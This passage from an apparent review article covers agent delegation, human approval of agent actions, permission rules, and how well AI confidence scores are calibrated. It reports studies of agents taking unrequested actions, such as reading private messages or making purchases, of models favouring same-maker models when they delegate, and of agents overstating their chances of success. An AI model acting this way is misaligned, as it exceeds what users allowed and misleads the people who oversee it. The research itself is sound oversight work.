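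Later studies mostly agree that teams gain little over a single agent when both have the same budget. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team of three roles did no better than one agent on simulated household tasks, even with two to three times the computing. *PACE* (2026) compares Kim and colleagues' results with Tran and Kiela's study of multi-step reasoning questions. In Tran and Kiela's study, one agent matched or beat a debating team at every budget of 500 or more "thinking" tokens, however accurate the single agent was. The team did better only at 100 tokens, which were too few for either to finish reasoning.

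Teams of agents look better than single agents when the task is long and the user will pay more. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) found that teams beat single agents on hard software projects but cost three to seven times as much. Cost also depended on the choice of models. A team of 17 agents running on different models came within 1.4 points of a strong five-agent team at 70% lower cost.

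### How well models choose other models

An orchestrator is often a language model itself, so its assignments depend partly on how well it can identify what other models are good at. In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each of 11 models a way to pass parts of a task to the others. The receiving model got only the instructions written for it, not the earlier work. The researchers had already measured each model's success rate on seven skills, such as numerical calculation and finding information, so they could check whether each part went to the model with the highest rate on the skill it needed.

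When the models knew only each other's names, they picked the best one 14% of the time, compared with about 10% for random picks among ten others. When the instructions included descriptions of every model, the rate was between 7.5% and 21%, depending on how the researchers wrote them. When the models could look up a description as needed, the rate was 29.5%.

Better choices did not improve the finished work. One likely reason is that the models seldom delegated, averaging from almost never to 0.4 times per task. Gao and colleagues estimate that perfect delegation would raise success by 15 to 31 points, but they call this an optimistic upper limit.

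Some models also favoured others from the same maker. GPT-5.5 passed work to other OpenAI models 3.65 times as often as chance would predict, though this figure is based on only 52 cases. Two DeepSeek models and one Google model showed a weaker preference, and Anthropic's models showed none. Another Google model passed work to other Google models less often than chance would predict. Even if no one intended it, such a preference can matter to a customer who pays for each call.

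Choosing the right agent doesn't guarantee a good result. *SwarmBench* (2026) found that current models are better at starting and assigning parts of a task than at combining the results into a coherent decision.

### Authority and responsibility

In all of this evidence, assignment means matching a task to the agent most likely to succeed. Tomašev and colleagues argue that whoever delegates a task also hands over authority to act and responsibility for the result, and needs grounds for trusting the recipient.

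In the discount bug example, the agent that is best at repairing the pricing code might work faster if it could read the customer database, but its skill is no reason to give it that access. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent which delegates part of a task should pass on only the permissions that part requires. The agent that tests the change then could not read customer records, even if the agent that gave it the work could.

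Responsibility gets harder to trace as the chain of agents grows. If the developer's agent hands work to a second agent, which hands some of it to a third, the developer can't reasonably check what the third one did. Under the proposal, each agent is responsible for everything it passes on and must check it. At certain points in the chain, an agent would have to either accept full liability for whatever happens further down or stop and ask the person for new authorization. An agent can't pay damages itself, so in practice a company would have to accept that liability.

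Trust should also depend on the task. An agent with a good general record may still be unsuitable for work where mistakes have serious consequences, and an agent can build a good record by accepting only easy jobs.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a design but report no experiment with it. Parts of it, such as markets where agents bid for work under automatically enforced contracts, are far from the tool the developer is using. But its account of delegation covers problems that accuracy figures don't measure. A tool could pick the most capable agent every time and still give it too much access, or leave nobody answerable when it fails.

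### Approving every assignment

One response is to require a person to approve each assignment. For the discount bug, the developer would then have to answer 11 questions on top of the current five. He could answer some of them sensibly, such as whether to split the job in three, but he would have little basis for judging which of two models writes better tests.

None of these studies measured how people approve assignments, but there is good evidence on how they approve actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run with no approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by Claude), compared with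 5% for new users.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users have changed how they supervise, letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting. The reasons for interrupting partly fit this interpretation. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

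*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who watch an agent and interrupt it read its approval requests less closely. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more interruptions anyway. A count of interruptions also doesn't measure how many errors people missed.

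Evidence from agents that handle users' files counts against asking users to approve everything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about such agents and found that weak human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned approvals off, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so the user couldn't have made an informed decision. A prompt reading "assign the repair to Model A" would also leave out what the repair would do to the files.

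Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the agent and benefits from fewer interruptions, but the independent studies also support this conclusion. Anthropic's figures suggest that tools could instead ask for approval only before irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. These appeared to make up only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from other companies' agents. However, Claude classified the actions, and nearly half of the sample came from software work, where mistakes are unusually easy to catch before release.

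### Rules set in advance

The main alternative is to set some rules once, before any work starts. The owner's firm could permit only certain models, limit spending per task and reserve some tasks for people. Tomašev and colleagues recommend giving standing permission for routine work that can be undone, but requiring new approval for each high-stakes task and limiting that approval to the task.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the best direct comparison, and its result is discouraging. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the person had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve or reject each action. For a second group, a model allowed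 some actions and asked about the rest. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

| | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 60% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| Model decides when to ask | 54% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| Rules set in advance | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

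The rules blocked the least, mostly because people put off their decisions until the moment of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People who had to review every action approved only 40% of the unrequested ones, though that is still a poor result for approving each step. Perhaps people relax when they believe their rules have already filtered out the worst actions, but the study can't confirm this, and Yan assigned some later participants only to the rules group. The firm rules worked as intended. "Never" blocked 31 unrequested actions without a prompt, and "allow" let 15 through.

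Rules about assignment may work better than Yan's, because software can enforce some of them exactly. For example, it can check whether a model is on the permitted list or whether a task has reached its spending limit. GitHub's *Copilot CLI auto model selection routes based on task* describes a working system that chooses a model based on how hard the task is and which models are available, but only from those that the customer's administrators allow.

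Reserving tasks for people is harder, because the software must recognise those tasks. Yan also tested a classifier that sorted agents' tools by what they could do, which missed 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. A rule such as "only people may change prices" would be hard to apply to the discount bug, because the fix changes what customers pay without changing any listed price. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the task required.

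For that reason, *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start, as well as following rules for different kinds of action. In the developer's case, the firm could allow three models, cap the job at $5 and two reassignments, and require a person to release any change to the live shop. The tool would show the developer its plan once, and he would approve the release at the end. Unless the job reached a limit, he would answer two questions instead of 16, both of which he could answer better than the tool could.

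The firm has to update the limits as prices and models change, and keep records to know whether the limits are working. Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* logged or audited what their agents did. If the owner or an administrator draws up the list of permitted models, the developer is interrupted less often but has no more say than before over which AI does his work.

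## What a confidence score measures and how far it can be trusted

A firm that sets rules in advance may want to base one on confidence scores. For example, it could let its tool finish any contract review scored 80% or above and send the rest to a lawyer. Whether this works depends on how the tool produces the scores and how closely they match the share of reviews that turn out to be correct.

### Five ways to produce a score

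A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next token, so one simple score is the average probability of the tokens in the answer. This measures how predictable the wording was, not how likely the claim is to be true. The problem is worse in models that write out their reasoning first. By the time such a model writes that clause 14 caps the supplier's liability, its reasoning has usually already reached that answer, so the tokens get probabilities close to 1. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason that token probabilities were far higher than accuracy in its tests. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026), a small model that predicted what users would like gave its choices an average probability of 0.75 when it was right and 0.72 when it was wrong. Many commercial models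 don't provide token probabilities.

A tool can also ask the model how confident it is. This works with any model and takes almost no extra computation, so most recent studies use it. But the reply is just more text from the same model, and it can change with the wording of the question.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If eight of ten answers are that clause 14 caps the liability, the score is 80%. This measures consistency, so a model that misreads the clause the same way every time scores 100%. Asking ten times also costs ten times as much as asking once. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), which describes a system for deciding when a robot should act on an instruction, notes that ten-answer votes are often unanimous, which leaves few distinct scores. Votes can also come from several models. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) treated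 such vote shares as probabilities and found them off by 5 to 25 points on average, too high on some tasks and too low on others.

A separately trained predictor reads the question and the answer and estimates whether the answer is right. Developers train it on old answers that someone has marked right or wrong, and it works best when new questions resemble the old ones. Damani and colleagues trained one whose scores were off by an average of 7 points on familiar questions and 24 points on questions from other datasets.

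The last method is the router's predicted chance of success, described earlier. It is based only on the request, so it can't reflect a mistake the model makes later.

The highest prediction also tends to be too high, because the router is more likely to recommend a model whose success rate it has overestimated. Suppose Models A, B and C would each succeed on 80% of contracts, and the router's estimates have independent errors of about four points, as they would if each were based on 100 past requests. The highest of the three estimates will average about 83%.

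### Calibration

A score is calibrated if things rated 80% succeed 80% of the time. Researchers usually measure the distance from this ideal with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort cases into bins by score, compare the average score in each bin with the share that were right, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more cases:

ECE = sum over all bins of (n ÷ N) × |accuracy − confidence|

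Here n is the number of cases in the bin and N is the total. Suppose the owner's firm has 100 old reviews that a lawyer has checked:

| Score | Reviews | Right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 (80%) | 10 points | 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 |
| 60% | 40 | 26 (65%) | 5 points | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.08. The scores average 78% and 74% of the reviews were right, so comparing only the overall figures would show a gap of four points. The gap is smaller than the ECE because the tool is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, and the two errors partly cancel.

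The ECE depends on the choice of bins, since putting all 100 reviews in one bin would give 0.04. For this reason, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) prefer the Brier score in *ConfidenceBench*. This is the average squared difference between each score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It needs no bins, but it also reflects qualities other than calibration, including accuracy.

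Poor calibration is often easy to correct when someone has checked enough outcomes. The firm could replace every 90% with 80% and every 60% with 65%. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) reports that a more careful version of this correction cut the ECE from 0.278 to 0.008 on mathematics problems. But a correction may not work for other kinds of tasks. Derner cites research in which corrections fitted in one field made calibration worse in about a third of the transfers to another.

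### Discrimination

A tool could get a perfect ECE on the firm's 100 reviews by printing "74%" on every one. The scores would match the overall success rate but wouldn't help the lawyer decide which reviews to check. To do that, the tool would have to give correct reviews higher scores than wrong ones, which is called discrimination.

The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right case has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The scores in the table above have an AUROC of about 0.59, which is poor. Relabelling 90% as 80% and 60% as 65% would not change the AUROC, because the reviews would stay in the same order.

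In real models too, a confidence method can be better than others at telling right answers from wrong ones and still be poorly calibrated. In one test by Damani and colleagues, token probabilities had the best AUROC of all the methods (0.72) but a very poor ECE (0.36).

To see why discrimination matters, suppose two AIs are each right 70% of the time and perfectly calibrated. One, Flat, always gives a confidence score of 70%. The other, Varied, gives 95% on half the cases and 45% on the rest. A person working alone is right 60% of the time.

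With Flat, the person does best by following every answer, and is right 70% of the time. With Varied, they can follow the answers marked 95% and rely on their own judgment for those marked 45%. They are then right on 95% of one half and 60% of the other, or 77.5% overall. Both AIs have the same accuracy and an ECE of zero, but Flat has an AUROC of 0.5 and Varied has about 0.8.

The calculation assumes that the person does equally well on both halves. If the cases that Varied often gets wrong are also hard for people, the person might be right on 75% of the easy half and 45% of the hard half, which is still 60% overall. The hard cases would then go to someone who does no better on them than Varied, and the total would drop back to 70%. A lawyer may well misread the same ambiguous clauses as the model, so a firm should measure how its lawyers do on the low-scoring cases before it counts on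 the gain.

### When a less accurate AI is more useful

Suppose Varied were right on only 35% of its hard half. Its accuracy would fall to 65%, below Flat's 70%, but the person would still reach 77.5% because they ignore its answers on that half. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) study when this happens. They call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity", a term from research on how well people know what they know.

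Their theory imagines the AI's confidence as two bell curves on a log-odds scale, one for its right answers and one for its wrong answers. The curves have the same width, and d is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The larger d is, the better the AI's confidence separates right from wrong. A person whose accuracy is h follows the AI whenever its confidence implies a better than h chance of being right, and otherwise keeps their own answer. If the AI's accuracy is a, the two together are right with probability

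h × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + d)] + a × [1 − Φ(r)]

where r = (logit h − logit a) ÷ d − d ÷ 2. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and logit p is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). The first bracket is the share of cases that the person decides alone, and the last term is the share where the person follows the AI and the AI is right. If the person is only guessing, they should always follow the AI, and then only its accuracy matters.

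Li and Steyvers tested the theory on 110 people in the United States. Participants watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was most common. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence, could change their own answer, and learned which colour was correct. Each did this 100 times with one of five AIs. The last column below shows the formula's result for 55%, the participants' average accuracy before advice.

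| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

People did better as the AI's confidence became more informative, even though its accuracy stayed at 66%. An AI that was right only 55% of the time helped people significantly more than three of the four AIs that were right 66% of the time. The formula's predictions are close to the results but somewhat too high for the more informative AIs with 66% accuracy, probably because people don't use scores perfectly.

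The experiment favoured confidence scores in two ways. Participants saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could learn how reliable the AI's scores were, whereas the owner might not find out for years that a review had got a penalty clause wrong. The AUROC of 0.99 was also far better than current language models usually achieve on hard work. At a more realistic 0.76, people gained only two points over those using an AI with useless scores. The next section covers how people treat scores without such feedback.

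### How well calibrated current models are

Most models' stated confidence is higher than their accuracy justifies, but the error depends heavily on the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, now mostly outdated, on six sets of questions, using a preregistered analysis plan. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but 79% of their answers were correct. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern also found in people.

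One of the tests varied difficulty while keeping the question the same. The models guessed the age at which a person of a given age and sex would die, and stated how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables supplied the true probability. For the one-year range, the models stated 34% on average, when the true probability was about 10%. Models that reason before answering were much better calibrated than those that don't, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04 compared with 0.15.

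ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 somewhat newer models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, which is the score for guessing at random and always stating 25%.

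Only scattered results exist for newer models. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models tried to identify who wrote a text. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time and stated an average confidence of 17.5%, so it was underconfident. GPT-6.1 Sol and two versions of Gemini 4 were somewhat overconfident. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated an average confidence of 43% but was right 5% of the time.

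A model can be well calibrated on one task and badly calibrated on another. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) had two models turn police reports of crashes into probabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's probabilities closely matched the judgements of human readers, but Claude Fable 5.1's did not. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) found that on questions about charts, which are easy for current models, GPT-5.6 Sol stated 98% confidence on average and was right 97% of the time. But a version of the same model was far too confident about research mathematics.

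In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open geometry problems that it estimated it had at least an even chance of solving, with a probability for each. The model then spent up to three weeks on the list. It solved nine of the 87 problems that were clearly stated and still open, whereas its estimates implied it would solve about 54.

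| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The ECE was 0.51, but the AUROC was 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems that it rated 75% or higher and only five of the other 70. A mathematician could therefore use the scores to choose which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve. The selection of problems probably exaggerates the model's overconfidence, since a problem was more likely to get on the list if the model had overestimated its chances of solving it.

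The contract review is closer to another of Sánchez's tests, in which six leading models searched folders of financial documents. When they had the whole folder to search, they correctly answered at least 92% of questions that required two linked look-ups, but only 38% to 71% of those that required five. Sánchez reports that the models state the same confidence whether they are right or wrong. The test had only 41 questions and comes from a company that works on auditing such answers, but it suggests that a high confidence score on a review with many cross-references deserves little trust.

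### Training models to state their confidence

Ordinary training encourages overconfidence. When developers train a model on questions with known answers, it typically earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues had the model also state a confidence q, between 0 and 1, and changed the reward to

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

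where "correct" is 1 or 0. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states 70%, it earns 0.49 on average. If it states 100%, it earns 0.40. A model might seem able to cheat by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0%, but that earns nothing. Damani and colleagues prove that the best strategy is always to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

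The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from several passages, with some of the passages removed. Compared with ordinary training, the new reward cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, and accuracy barely changed (62.1% compared with 63.0%). The AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the confidence scores also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which rescaling alone would not achieve. On six other sets of questions the ECE was 0.21, much better than the 0.46 from ordinary training but still a large error. A follow-up, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the model's confidence in its reasoning.

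The method needs answers that software can mark. It is harder to apply to contract reviews, where two lawyers may disagree about whether a review is right.

### Agents that predict their own success

Agents have more chances to fail than a model that answers once, and their predictions of success are worse. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 100 hard programming tasks. For each task, another agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success, either before work started or after reading the finished code.

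| | Predicted success after the work | Actual success | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code did not improve the estimates and may have made them less informative, though the differences are small enough to be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix reassures the reviewing agent. In one case where the fix failed, the agent had estimated a 45% chance of success before seeing the code, because it had noticed that the fix depended on an obscure setting. Once it saw neat code, it raised its estimate to 82%.

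Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs before it gave a score reduced the overconfidence. For GPT-5.2 Codex, this lowered the scores for good and bad code about equally, and simply rescaling the scores could have worked better. For the other two models, it also seemed to make the scores better at separating good code from bad, but this sample was small too.

Watching an agent work does not reliably show whether it will fail. Claude's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, 2025) found that several models instead became more overconfident as they worked.

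In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models search the web for hard-to-find facts and state their confidence at every step. Halfway through the tasks, no scoring method had an average AUROC above 0.60. At the end, stated confidence reached 0.85. This final score separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did for every model and benchmark, and usually better than agreement among eight complete runs.

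The early scores failed largely because the agents kept changing direction, which they did in 87% of runs on one benchmark. In one run, an agent looking for a headmaster who became an ambassador stated 70% confidence in a line of search that it soon dropped. Its confidence had fallen to 55% just before the search that found the right man. A score given halfway reflects confidence in a plan that the agent may abandon, so Li, Yu and colleagues recommend waiting for the final score and starting again if it is low.

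Final scores worked well here and badly for code, probably largely because the tasks differ. An agent that finds a web page matching every clue has good evidence that its answer is right, but code can look correct and still fail a test that the agent never saw. The discount bug from the last section is an example, and the developer would learn more from running good tests than from the agent's confidence.

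Training can improve agents' calibration too. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent for predicting whether it would eventually complete a simulated household task, and its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent became better at recognising, from its first step, which tasks it would fail, but remained much weaker at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Some of the apparent skill in Hathidara's experiments on recorded runs may also be trivial, because in two of three environments a formula using only the number of steps so far and the output length predicted success at least as well as the trained agent's confidence.

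### Why "best model" is harder to check

Users can test a confidence score for an answer by checking whether the answer is correct. If the tool gives its claim about clause 14 a score of 82%, a lawyer can read the clause to see whether the claim is right. Enough of these checks will show how well the scores are calibrated.

Suppose the tool instead gives an 82% chance that Model B is the best of three models for the contract. The firm can't check this by reading Model B's review alone, because Models A and C never reviewed the contract. Checking 100 such scores would take 300 marked reviews, one by each model for each contract, and in normal use the firm would have only the 100 by Model B.

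The firm's records could show perfectly accurate predictions even when the tool recommends the wrong model. If the tool predicts that Model B will succeed on 82% of contracts and Model B does, the prediction is calibrated. But Model A might have succeeded on 90%, and the records wouldn't show that.

Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, try to estimate from ordinary records how the models that weren't chosen would have done. If a router sends the hardest contracts to Model A, a simple comparison makes Model A look worse than it is. Their method corrects for this by estimating how likely the router was to pick each model for each request. It works only if the records include everything that influenced both the choice and the result, and if every model sometimes gets every kind of request. If the router always sends long contracts to Model B, no statistical correction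 can recover how Model A would have done on them. To find out, the tool would sometimes have to use a model it predicts will do worse. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) describes this exploration as costly, and a customer with an important contract might reasonably object to being part of it.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk*, tried four methods on each of 4,181 mathematics problems, ranging from a single attempt to a long discussion among several agents that used about 34 times as many tokens. The model's confidence in its single attempt was a good guide to whether that attempt had failed (AUROC 0.88), but a poor guide to which of the methods that used more tokens would help. On a measure where random guessing would score 0.04, it scored 0.10 at identifying the problems that only the long discussion would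 solve. A low confidence score can therefore justify trying another method, but it doesn't show which one to try.

Even complete data may not be enough to show that a router helps. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* had results for eight small models on all 1,100 questions, but with its strict margins of error, it couldn't show that any of the routers chosen in advance was better than using one model for everything.

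A firm also has limited time to collect outcomes before a model changes. It would need roughly 630 marked reviews to measure a success rate of about 82% to within three points either way. At 300 contracts a year, that takes more than two years, and longer if only some contracts get scores near 82%. The studies in this section that appeared between September and November 2026 tested three successive versions of Claude Fable. The firm has to start collecting outcomes again for answer scores when its model is updated, and for "best model" scores when any model on the list changes.

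Some routers adapt to new models quickly. In *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere* (2026), adding a new model improved a router's results after the router had seen only 16 examples of that model's work. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) replaced the three models its router used most, gave the router written descriptions of the new ones, and kept 91% of the original performance without retraining. These results measure only how well the routers choose models. Sixteen examples may be enough for a router to choose sensibly, but they are too few to show whether a confidence score of 82% is accurate.

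The owner's firm could send a random 5% of its contracts to a second model and compare the reviews, but that would give it only 15 pairs a year. A large provider could collect thousands of such pairs in a day. It would seldom learn which review was right, though, because that depends on a lawyer's judgement or a later dispute that the provider never sees.

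## What people do when they are shown a confidence score

Even an accurate score is useful only if people respond to it sensibly. Experiments measure the response in three ways. Trust is how much people say they trust an AI, for example on a seven-point scale. Reliance is how much they follow it, for example the share of its suggestions they accept. Decision accuracy is how often their final decision is right. A score can change one of these without changing the others. If a high score led the owner to accept every finding in her contract review, her reliance would rise, but her decisions would get worse wherever the findings were wrong.

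### Following the score without deciding better

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early test in which 72 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person from the 1994 US census, such as age and occupation, and how many people in ten with the same age or occupation earned that much. They won five cents for a right prediction and lost two for a wrong one. Half the participants also saw a confidence score, phrased as the number of times out of ten that the AI was right about similar people.

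Participants who saw the confidence score followed the AI more when its confidence was high than when it was low, even in a version where they had to hand over the decision without seeing the AI's prediction. But their final decisions were no more accurate. People struggled with the same cases as the AI, so when they rejected a low-confidence prediction, their own guess was no better. With only 36 people in each half, the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

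*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) did find an improvement on a similar task. Its 272 participants predicted whether Californians earned more than $80,000, in ten practice cases and 40 that counted towards a bonus. After each case, they learned whether they had been right. The AI was right on 80% of the cases.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
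| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, and a notice beforehand that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The answer and a confidence score | 82.5% |
| The answer and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people with no AI. Those who saw a confidence score got one more case right out of 40 than they would have by copying the AI every time. Behzad and colleagues compared each group's accuracy only with that of the group with no AI, so the 3.5-point difference between people who saw the answer alone and those who also saw a score is less certain.

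The last display shows people where the AI is strong or weak. The researchers grouped past cases by the AI's mistakes, then showed how often the AI had been right in the new case's group. A router that looks up similar past requests already has a number like this.

Both displays helped mainly because people accepted more right answers. The odds of accepting a right answer (the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of rejecting it) were about twice as high as for people who saw only the answer. Acceptance of wrong answers did not change significantly overall, but this average combines two opposite effects. The researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the AI's errors came with a low score and half with a high one. The confidence score cut the odds of accepting the low-scoring errors by about 40% and nearly tripled the odds of accepting the high-scoring ones. The display of accuracy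 on similar people affected acceptance of the high-scoring errors slightly less, but the two displays did not differ significantly.

A score therefore prevents some mistakes but causes new ones. Which effect is larger depends on how many errors get high scores, and so on the score's discrimination. Neither effect showed up in participants' stated trust in the AI's suggestions, which was about the same in every group that had an AI.

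### What readers infer from wording

Most AI answers come without a confidence score, so readers have to guess from the wording how sure the model is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well 301 people did this with three models that are now old. In the first set of experiments, 122 people read a question, a model's answer and its explanation, then estimated how likely the answer was to be right. They could not see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities. The models' internal confidence varied widely across the questions, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

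Readers overestimated the answers' accuracy and were worse than the models' internal confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. The other 179 people read explanations in nine versions, which combined three lengths with three levels of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made readers more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers estimated accuracy better and were better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

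These results mostly concern what people believe about an answer rather than what they do with it, but they suggest the owner would find a long, fluent contract review convincing partly because of its length. Matching the review's wording to the model's confidence would help her only if that confidence is informative, and token probabilities often are not.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

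| Phrase before the answer | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I am certain" | 96% |
| "I'm sure" | 88% |
| "I'm pretty certain" | 80% |
| "I'm fairly sure" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty sure" | 52% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe" | 4% |

The figures are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the difference between "fairly sure" and "pretty sure" may come from only four judgements. The drop at the bottom is too large to be due to chance. "I'm not sure" was also the most common hedge that chat models produced. If a model uses it for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, people may discard the answer.

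Numbers can distinguish 60% from 70% more clearly than words can, but that doesn't prove that people make better decisions with numbers. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would give two groups the same answers, labelled "70%" for one group and "fairly sure" for the other, and compare their decisions.

### Hedging the wrong answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues found in 2024 that hedges such as "I'm not sure" made people less confident in a model's answers and less likely to accept them. This is an improvement only if the additional answers people reject are more often wrong than right.

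*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with a puzzle. A player describes a piece, and an AI tries to pick it from 24 similar pieces. The player usually can't see which piece the AI picked. The researchers showed 210 people recordings of these games and asked whether they would accept the AI's move or step in. The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time. The last column of the table combines the two acceptance rates to estimate how often people decided correctly.

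| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's usual message | 79% | 78% | 42% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| The description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| The description, with hedges when the model was unsure | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| The usual message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

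People shown the usual message accepted right and wrong moves equally often. They would have done better by rejecting every move, which would have been right 64% of the time. A precise description helped considerably because people could compare it with the piece they wanted.

The third row shows the best that hedges could achieve. The researchers used the answer key to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, which a real tool can't do. In the fourth row, they hedged whenever the model's own stated uncertainty was high. Of the moves hedged this way, 69% were wrong, barely more than the 64% among all moves. When they hedged a right move this way, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. Overall, people seemed to do no better than with the description alone, and the differences between those two groups were small enough to be chance.

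Both kinds of hedge made the AI sound about equally unsure, but only one helped people decide. A company that measured only how confident its AI sounded to users would have missed that difference. The participants also only said what they would do, in games that had already finished.

### Changing the number to change the decision

If people misjudge probabilities, a tool could compensate by displaying a different number. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments. In the first, 150 people saw a forecast of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the second, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve a loan, before and after seeing the probability that the borrower would repay it. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the outcome of each.

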